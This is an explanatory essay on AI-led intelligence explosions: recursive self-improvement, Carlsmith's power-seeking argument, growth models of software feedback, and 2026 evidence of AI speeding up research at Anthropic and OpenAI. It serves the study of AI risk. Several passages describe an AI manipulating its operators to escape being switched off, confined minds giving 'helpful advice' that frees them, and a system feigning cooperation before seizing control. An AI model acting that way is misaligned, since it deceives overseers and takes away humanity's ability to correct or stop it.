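# Intelligence explosions led by AI rather than humans: would the outcome be bad for humanity?

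## What is an intelligence explosion that humans do not lead?

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems design more capable AI systems at an accelerating rate. The name comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could, that machine could design a better one still, and people would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans needed to make. The loop in which each system helps build a more capable successor is now called recursive self-improvement.

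Good attached the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that later writers often omit this condition. It is an odd one, because humans might not know how to control the machine, so the machine would have to be willing to explain the method to them.

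Good changed his mind about how an intelligence explosion would end. In 1959, in a passage that appears in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), he thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that it was important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By 1998, in a biographical note that Barrat obtained from a friend of Good's, he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from preventing a takeover by the machines.

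A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, though writers set different thresholds. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) used three grades. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to systems that surpass the combined intelligence of humanity. The difference matters when considering whether machines could overpower people, because a machine could be more intelligent than every individual and still be weaker than a large state.

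### Machine routes and human routes

The concept of an intelligence explosion does not require machines to lead it. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers defines an explosion as a rapid increase to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. This definition also covers enhanced humans who work out how to enhance the next humans further.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive:

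- Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Intelligent computers are clearly a machine route. Interfaces and biological enhancement are human routes because they make a person smarter. Networks are harder to classify because Vinge counted their users as part of the intelligence that would emerge. He grouped networks and interfaces as "Intelligence Amplification", which he thought would be much easier than building AI from scratch because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. In 1993, he guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top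 marks on any written intelligence test in existence. He had hoped to find that the human routes were also clearly safer, but reported that he could not.

Chalmers distinguished human-based AI from non-human-based AI by origin. Human-based AI extends human minds, either by enhancing brains or by whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain as software. Non-human-based AI is a designed system that was never a person. Origin matters to Chalmers because an extended or emulated human probably keeps the basic values of its human source, while the makers of a non-human system have to put the values in. If they program it directly, they may be able to specify those values explicitly. If it learns or evolves, they control only the starting state, the learning procedure and what the procedure rewards.

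An intelligence explosion is human-led if humans direct the AI research and do most of it. Emulated humans count as humans here, so an explosion that came from AI research done by a community of them would be human-led even though it ran entirely on computers. A programme that uses a learned system with no human ancestry can also be human-led, as long as engineers decide what the system works on and do most of the inventing themselves.

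Humans can also lose the lead partway through an explosion. Chalmers suspected that human enhancement that keeps a biological core would be at best the first stage, since biological tissue limits processing speed and brain architecture may limit much else. Beyond some point, he thought, either the enhancers would drop the biological core or someone would design wholly new systems. If he was right, starting with human enhancement does not guarantee that humans will still be leading at the end.

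### What "led" means

An intelligence explosion is AI-led when AI systems do and direct most of the work that raises intelligence. AI leadership is a matter of degree, and it helps to ask separately who does the research, who chooses its aims and who can stop it.

The most extreme case for the research itself is what Amadori and colleagues call automated AI R&D, in which AI systems perform most or all of the work needed to advance AI and the supply of human experts no longer sets the pace. Good expected research to reach this point. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. In much less automated arrangements, AI systems write the code and run the experiments while people pick the projects and judge the results.

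A laboratory could let AI systems run every experiment and still decide what its next system is for. Chalmers described a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which the makers give the first greater-than-human systems a strong aversion to creating successors. People then study each generation before they let it build another. AI systems might do nearly all the design work in this process while humans kept control of the aims. Chalmers thought it very far from foolproof. Good values in one generation do not ensure good values in the next. In a crisis, a well-meaning system might have to build a powerful successor before it had time to get the successor's values right.

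The ability to stop the process may be the most fragile of these powers, though it looks like the simplest. By 1970 some people had proposed being ready to cut the machine's power. Good replied, in a passage lukeprog reproduces, that the machine could recommend who its operators should be, recommend paying them well, and select older men who did not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. The early steps involve no force, only advice that people accept. Vinge made a similar point about confinement. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of their own time, he argued, they could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

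Humans could also retain every technical means of stopping an intelligence explosion and still choose not to use them. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might block the creation of human-level AI because of the risks, the consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first. This was an informal discussion, not a survey, but Good blamed the same mechanism in 1998.

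If AI systems ran and directed the research, humans would not be leading it, even if they kept a usable veto. The veto would still be very valuable to them.

### The pessimistic argument

Vinge complained that Good had caught the essence of the runaway and then passed over its most disturbing consequence. A machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. The analogy is suggestive, but the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, found two holes in arguments of this type. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, and the fate of mice was never in their hands. And chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas humans will control much of the process that produces AI systems. To get from "more intelligent than us" to "bad for us" takes an argument with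 more steps. The standard one runs:

1. AI systems come to drive their own improvement at an accelerating rate.
2. The minds that result do not share human aims.
3. Most aims give such minds reason to gather resources, without a limit that humans could live with.
4. Humans need some of those resources, and neither the low cost of sparing humans, nor trade, nor law, nor rival AI systems will prevent the taking.
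5. So AI systems kill humans or disempower them.

A misaligned AI system is one whose aims conflict with what its makers or humanity want, though it need not be hostile. Chalmers gives the example of a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, and he would not expect humans to survive alongside it in the long run. A takeover is when AI systems gain control over humanity's future against humanity's will. People who expect a takeover disagree about what it would look like. Amadori and colleagues found some accounts in which a single system feigns cooperation and then strikes, and others in which people gradually cede control as AI systems replace them in the economy and in government. The phrase "against humanity's will" fits the gradual version less well, since people may agree to each step and object only to the result.

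On Carlsmith's account, misalignment is worse than an ordinary malfunction because a capable agent with conflicting aims would work against the people who wanted to contain it. Nuclear contamination, by comparison, is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread.

The premises mix empirical and conceptual claims, so different things would count against them. That AI systems will drive their own improvement at an accelerating rate is an empirical forecast. Good's reasoning makes it plausible, but nobody can work out from a definition of intelligence how much faster research goes when the researchers improve. The claim about aims is partly conceptual, because it depends on whether great intelligence by itself leads a mind to decent values. If it does not, which values the makers manage to instil is an empirical question. The claim that most aims give reason to gather resources is a conceptual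 point about means and ends. The further claim that AI systems would do so "without a limit that humans could live with" depends on which aims they actually end up with. How much a superintelligence would give up by sparing humans, and whether trade, law or rivals would hold it back, are almost entirely empirical questions about a situation nobody has observed.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as claims that evidence can support or undermine. Two examples are that some capable AI systems will learn goals that diverge from the intended ones in unforeseen ways, and that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals. Claims about "some" systems are much easier to confirm than claims about the systems that come to lead an explosion. A well-documented case of a program pursuing the wrong goal supports the first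 kind of claim but does little to settle the second.

The five lines also don't explain how AI systems that are good at improving AI become able to take what humans need. Chalmers noted that these are separate capacities. An explosion in the ability to program brings an explosion in the ability to wage war or take over the world only to the extent that these abilities are correlated. He called that extent an open question, although he suspected that enough abilities would rise together to make the explosion matter.

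The early texts offer little support for the premise about resources, even though without it AI systems could have alien aims and large appetites and still leave humans alone. Good's often-quoted passage doesn't mention resources. Vinge listed physical extinction as one possibility but gave no resource argument for it. Chalmers discussed the premise in about a sentence, saying that humans and AI systems that share a physical environment "may be competing for common physical resources", such as space and energy, and that makers might reduce the danger by constraining what the systems need.

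Suppose that each premise is only probable. The probability that all four hold is

$$P(1)\times P(2\mid 1)\times P(3\mid 1,2)\times P(4\mid 1,2,3),$$

where each factor is the probability of one premise given the ones before it. At 90% apiece the product is about 66%. At 80% it is 41%, and at 50% it is 6%. So someone who finds every step quite likely can consistently think the whole more likely false than true. Two cautions apply. The product is a floor under the probability of the conclusion, since humans might lose control of their future in some way the argument does not describe. And the factors are conditional, so it is a mistake to estimate each premise in isolation and then multiply. The resource premise shows why. It requires four separate protections to fail, which sounds like a tall order, but a system strong enough to ignore the law might well be strong enough to ignore trading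 partners too, and then the failures come together.

Even a sound argument for the fifth line would leave open whether the outcome would be bad. Carlsmith treats it as a separate premise that permanent human disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it would destroy humanity's long-term potential, and he does not assume that humans should always keep power. Chalmers thought that replacing humans with machines would plausibly be bad from the human standpoint, but he saw a case for calling it good from a neutral one, at least for someone who ties the value of lives to intelligence and complexity. "Bad for humanity" refers to the human standpoint, and by that standard death or imposed disempowerment is bad with little further argument.

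The main camps in the current debate accept different amounts of the argument. In the classification of Amadori and colleagues, adherents of the "extinction doctrine" accept roughly all of it. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" also expect AI systems to take over AI research, but they believe that the operators will be able to control a superintelligence, so the danger depends on which country or company builds it first. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" generally reject the argument's first steps and expect AI to automate a large share of human work more slowly, without a transformation that could end human civilization.

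Even if machine minds do not improve at an accelerating rate, and so there is no intelligence explosion, most of Carlsmith's argument still stands. It has six premises and puts little emphasis on recursive self-improvement. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that plan with an accurate understanding of what power would get them. He argues that people will have strong incentives to build such systems, that building safe ones will be much harder than building ones that merely look safe enough to deploy, and that some will seek power until humanity has permanently lost it. He put the chance of all this by 2070 at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% a year later, but called the estimate highly unstable.

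## Why might machine minds improve at an accelerating rate?

The pessimistic argument starts from the premise that AI systems come to drive their own improvement at an accelerating rate. Good thought this followed almost immediately from the idea of an ultraintelligent machine. Chalmers split the reasoning into three steps: there will be AI, then AI+, then AI++. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to say which step fails. He qualified each step with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops capable systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a war, a lack of interest or a ban.

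Chalmers offered two arguments for the first step. The brain is a machine, and engineers should eventually be able to emulate it closely. Evolution also produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, ought to manage it faster. The second step depends on the method used for the first. If a learning algorithm yields a human-level system, a better algorithm or a longer run will probably yield a smarter one. Whole brain emulation is different because, past a certain point, a more accurate copy of a brain is no smarter. Emulated people on fast hardware might do the research that leads to AI+, but building AI+ would require another method.

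### The proportionality thesis

Good's runaway is the third step, from AI+ to AI++. It rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on it. If every generation builds a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the forty-ninth successor is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original. If a 10% gain instead leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the process can run for ever and never get more than about 21% above where it began. (Both figures assume that percentages of intelligence make sense. Chalmers admitted that for any measure on which the argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails.)

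Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he argued against them only briefly. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet it made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad finds two faults with this example. First, it covers a single moment at the very start of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. Second, it treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, though plenty of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. These faults make the example weak evidence. Chalmers can still reply that the thesis need only hold for some class of systems and for a limited number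 of generations, but at 10% a generation, that still requires about 49 successes in a row.

The thesis also doesn't specify how long a sequence of ever-smarter systems would take, which could be a month or ten thousand years. Chalmers distinguished the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster machines design still faster machines. He quotes a version from a 1996 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles after every two years of work as the researchers experience it. Once the researchers are themselves machines, each doubling also speeds up their work, so the doublings take two years, then one, then six months, and the infinite series fits into four years. Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete.

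*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), his more careful treatment, frames the problem as one of returns on investment: if an AI system uses its cognitive work to improve its own cognition, how much more cognitive work does it get back? He introduced the question with an analogy to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The neutron level's growth depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. At k = 1.0006, the level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, by the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same k on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

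The distinction between prompt and delayed returns carries over well to AI, though Yudkowsky warned that he was not arguing by analogy. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) separates a software feedback loop from two hardware loops, one through better chip technology and one through the production of more chips. Developers can use a better training method as soon as they train the next system, but they have to wait for a factory to make a better chip. The fastest scenario is therefore one in which software alone drives the feedback loop, and most of the recent argument is about that scenario.

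Yudkowsky expected high returns, partly because of human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in cognition do not seem to have become exponentially harder. He called this argument "incredibly oversimplified". He also observed that humans achieved compound growth through farming, science and computers without being able to rework their own neurons, which an AI system could do.

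### The growth model

Most quantitative work now borrows a model from the economics of research. Let A be the quality of AI software, for instance the amount of cognitive work that a given stock of chips can do, and let E be research effort. Then

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=c\,E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}.$$

The left side is the growth rate of software quality, and c is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the pace, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If β is positive, ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

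Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Software that is twice as good supplies twice the research labour, so E rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to

$$A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β exceeds 1. The ratio r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

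In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) give a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next doubling needs only three papers, it takes 1.5 months, and progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the number of papers needed more than doubles with each doubling of efficiency.

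Two cases in the full model differ only in which exponent is larger. Take λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, so that r = 1.5. Each doubling takes 2 to the power −0.25, or 0.84, times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the total time for all the doublings there could ever be is

$$\frac{6}{1-0.841}\approx 38\text{ months}.$$

Swap the two exponents and r falls to 0.67. Each doubling now takes 1.19 times as long as the last.

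| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Time for twenty (about a millionfold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.84 | 31 months | 36 months |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.19 | 12 years | 82 years |

The top and bottom rows are hard to tell apart early on. After 22 months there have been five doublings in the accelerating case and three in the slowing case, a difference that someone measuring software quality could easily miss.

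No real system can follow the accelerating curve all the way to infinity. After forty doublings, each further doubling would take about four hours, which is too short to train a large model and test whether it is any better. Before that, either the easy ideas run out faster than the formula allows or the software nears the physical limits of the chips, and r drops below 1. Thorstad gives a good example of the mistake of ignoring such limits. A well-known 1960 model fitted accelerating growth to world population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. An infinite result therefore means that some limit the model leaves out will stop the acceleration, and the useful question is how far growth gets before then.

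Software can improve quickly even if each doubling takes longer than the last. In one case Eth and Davidson consider, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold within a year. The first doubling is so fast because the computing power used to train a frontier system can then run a huge number of copies of it, by their estimate many millions within a few years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) bases its whole case on this jump in research labour. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and the paper estimates that AI cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI research effort catches up with human effort, the total grows much faster, whether or not r is above 1.

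### What is the value of r?

The estimates of r come from comparing how fast a type of software has improved with how fast research effort on it has grown. Eth and Davidson rely on work by the research group Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. For computer vision, the median estimate was 1.4, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.8 and 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson give these other estimates less weight because the programs are further from frontier AI.

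Ho and Whitfill, two of Epoch's own researchers, have since argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data cannot settle the matter. They first measured research effort by counting published papers, and got central estimates of r above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, all with very wide uncertainty. They then measured effort by OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of language-model software about threefold. If computing power gets two-thirds of the weight in research effort and staff one-third, as their figures suggest, r is about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1 for an explosion.

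Neither measure is good. A count of language-model papers leaves out ideas from elsewhere, such as residual connections (shortcuts between layers), which came from computer vision. Figures for a single company leave out everything it learned from universities. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than effort at the companies, so including it would raise r.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden tried to include this uncertainty in a forecast. They held computing power fixed, made research labour proportional to the level of software, and ran the model many times with the unknown quantities drawn at random from wide ranges. In the runs, full automation initially sped up software progress by between 2 and 32 times, and progress then accelerated with a probability of 60%. They estimated about a 60% chance that at least three years'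 worth of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years' worth would. One reader objected that half the inputs to one of the main estimates came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and worried that the formal presentation would hide this. The objection seems fair, since the percentages summarise informed opinion and shouldn't be treated as measurements.

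### Experiments, and tasks that stay human

So far E has meant labour. But AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and in a software-only explosion the stock of chips stays where it is. Suppose effort combines computing power K and labour L as

$$E=K^{\epsilon}L^{1-\epsilon}.$$

With K fixed and L rising in step with A, effort grows only as A to the power 1 − ε, and the condition for acceleration becomes (1 − ε)r > 1. Ho and Whitfill estimate ε from the share of research money spent on computing power, which they put between 0.59 and 0.75. If ε is two-thirds, r would have to exceed 3 for an explosion, and even the top of the computer-vision range is 2.4. Their own central estimates of r all fall below 1 when multiplied by 1 − ε.

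This objection is serious, and the problem could be worse than the formula suggests. If research strictly needs both inputs, so that more thinking can't replace missing experiments, then effort grows only as fast as computing power and r hardly matters. But the correction could also be too large. Researchers with more time can design better experiments and need fewer of them. The ratio of researchers to chips has already changed by orders of magnitude without a shortage of either stopping progress. Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms let experiments run on less computing power. If a threefold gain in efficiency allows three times as many useful experiments on the same chips, then the effective K rises along with A, and the correction disappears. The correction remains if the experiments that matter are close to the full size of a frontier system, because frontier systems grow to use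 whatever hardware is available.

Ho and Whitfill propose testing how much discovery depends on computing power, for example by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. More chips and power stations would also ease the limit on computing, but only as fast as industry can build them.

The model also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. With enough of them, software quality in the model goes to infinity almost immediately, which is implausible because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

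A different cap applies while humans still do part of the work. If AI systems do a fraction f of the work s times faster and people do the rest at the old speed, the whole goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

With f = 0.9, the result can never exceed 10, however large s becomes. Thorstad applies the same arithmetic to the parts of an algorithm and concludes that a single process that resists speeding up can hold back recursive self-improvement as a whole. Eth and Davidson avoid this limit by definition, because their loop begins only when AI systems can do every research task. Before then, they say, people would move to the tasks that AI systems can't do, which would raise the cap but not remove it. Even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI research into a year, but the cap rules out continued acceleration for as long as the human share stays at a tenth.

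### Thorstad's other objections

More broadly, Thorstad thinks that sustained, accelerating growth over several orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim, and that its defenders haven't given strong enough reasons for it. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty drugs approved by American regulators, but in the 2000s it yielded less than one. He argues that replacing the researchers with AI systems would not help, because the difficulty comes from the problem rather than from whoever is working on it.

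He is right about that, but the growth model already includes the difficulty, as β. Acceleration depends on whether that difficulty rises faster than the supply of research labour. In his own example, Moore's law, hardware capacity doubles every two years. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so it took about eighteen times the effort to maintain that pace. That is roughly 21 doublings of capacity for a little over four doublings of effort, or an r of about 5. This figure can't be assumed to hold for AI software, but it shows that ideas can get much harder to find while r stays far above 1.

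Physical limits are certain to matter eventually. The best transistors are already only about ten atoms across, and Thorstad expects other routes to better AI to meet similar limits. Chalmers had already argued that evolution is unlikely to have stopped just short of the highest possible intelligence, and that known sources of energy should last for many generations of AI+. In Davidson and Houlden's simulations, software can improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude between the first fully automated research and its limits. Even the low end is about twenty doublings. If they are anywhere near right, physical limits will determine how far an explosion goes but have little effect on whether it starts.

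The strongest remaining objection is that all those doublings may add little intelligence. Thorstad cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would call today's computers 33 million times more intelligent. If each doubling of A adds an equal step of intelligence, intelligence would still accelerate as the doublings came faster. But the total gain would then be twenty steps, or perhaps fifty, and it is unclear whether that would be enough to reach superintelligence. Ho and Whitfill make a related point that most models of this process describe AI systems becoming more numerous, whereas people worry about AI systems becoming smarter. An infinite number of copies of GPT-2,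 a language model that could barely stay coherent, would arguably change very little.

### Could one system pull ahead?

Progress could accelerate across a whole industry without a single project leaving everyone else behind. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether one project could pull that far ahead in a long series of blog posts in 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

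Hanson asked readers to imagine an investor considering UberTool, a company whose tools are supposedly very good at improving one another. UberTool plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can emerge suddenly and dominate most industries. He thought the nearest real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why UberTool's plan should seem sensible for a small team of AI minds if it sounds silly for a company.

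Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He preferred the precedent of the human brain, which did give one species a decisive lead. He thought the thing to watch is how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next round of work. Engelbart's tools made his engineers somewhat more productive without changing the engineers themselves, whereas an AI system that improves its own algorithms becomes a better engineer. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AI systems should gain more from earlier wins than human teams with tools do.

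Suppose two laboratories follow the same accelerating curve as before, with r = 1.5, but one is three months behind and neither copies from the other. The leader's software is about 1.4 times as good at the start, 2.2 times as good after two years, and nearly 60 times as good after three. If the exponents are swapped, so that r is below 1, the same three-month lead shrinks from a factor of 1.5 to 1.2 over the three years. So a small head start can turn into dominance, but only if r stays above 1 for long enough and the follower can't copy the leader.

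Hanson listed more than a dozen things that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest, and he put the most weight on copying. He thought information leaks were the main reason farming and industry spread so much more evenly than earlier innovations. Engineers change jobs, products reveal how they work, and shared standards make a rival's ideas easier to use. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added, among other things, that several competitors can use the same good design, whereas an AI system that takes over poorly defended computers on the internet may then defend them against other AI systems.

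## How much of AI development do AI systems already drive?

The growth model describes a laboratory in which AI systems do all the research. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in an essay of 30 November 2026 that AI can't yet build its own successor without people but may be able to in the near future (covered in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). For now, the relevant measure is how much AI systems speed up human researchers.

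### The METR assessment

The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI systems. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this was equivalent to about two and a half people working full time. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

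In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

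The interval understates the uncertainty. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, it was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

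The findings also depend on whether unreleased models are included. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The blogger thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and otherwise no change of pace. A jump alone no longer fits once the unreleased models are added, but dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. The distinction matters because a company gains only once from introducing a larger class of model, whereas a steeper slope means that progress stays faster.

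METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Readers can't check this figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. That's a reasonable concern, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR's own team disagreed about how to read the evidence.

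Before METR's assessment, the public had only Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

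Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, has a threshold for progress that is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if automated research is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Anthropic has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stands against the policy, within weeks of METR's report.

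### Mostly assistants

AI can speed up research without leading it. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speedup came mainly from AI assistance and less from fully autonomous work, though METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish understood METR to have concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. However, humans still supervise the work that counts as led by Claude, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company's index also measures how much of the work Claude leads rather than how difficult that work is, so the 26% could well be the easier part.

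Simple arithmetic helps reconcile the two accounts. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. So if AI has multiplied the output of Anthropic's researchers several times over, most of the gain must come from the 74% of the work that Claude doesn't lead.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI wrote that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

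Kirgis and colleagues ran a more independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished conference papers, so the agents could not have seen the answers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using an OpenAI model, had much the same outcome. Two case studies are a small sample, and Anthropic has unreleased models newer than those tested. Still, the failure fits METR's account. The agents could carry out a project but did not produce research that experts on the question would accept. In an AI-led laboratory, nobody but the agents would be there to notice this failure.

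### How much faster are the researchers?

If overall progress has doubled because of AI, the researchers themselves must have sped up by much more. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to estimate by how much. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. Her inference goes as follows:

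1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Training compute has not grown any faster than before, so software has to supply all of the extra progress. Cotra estimates that software must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as it used to. She widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, and experiment compute has not sped up either, research labour has to rise by the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times.
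3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. After months at the doubled pace, the researchers need a still larger boost merely to maintain it. Cotra's final estimate is "maybe" a tenfold gain.

She uses "tenfold" to mean the equivalent of giving every researcher ten days to work for each calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because large teams waste effort on coordination.

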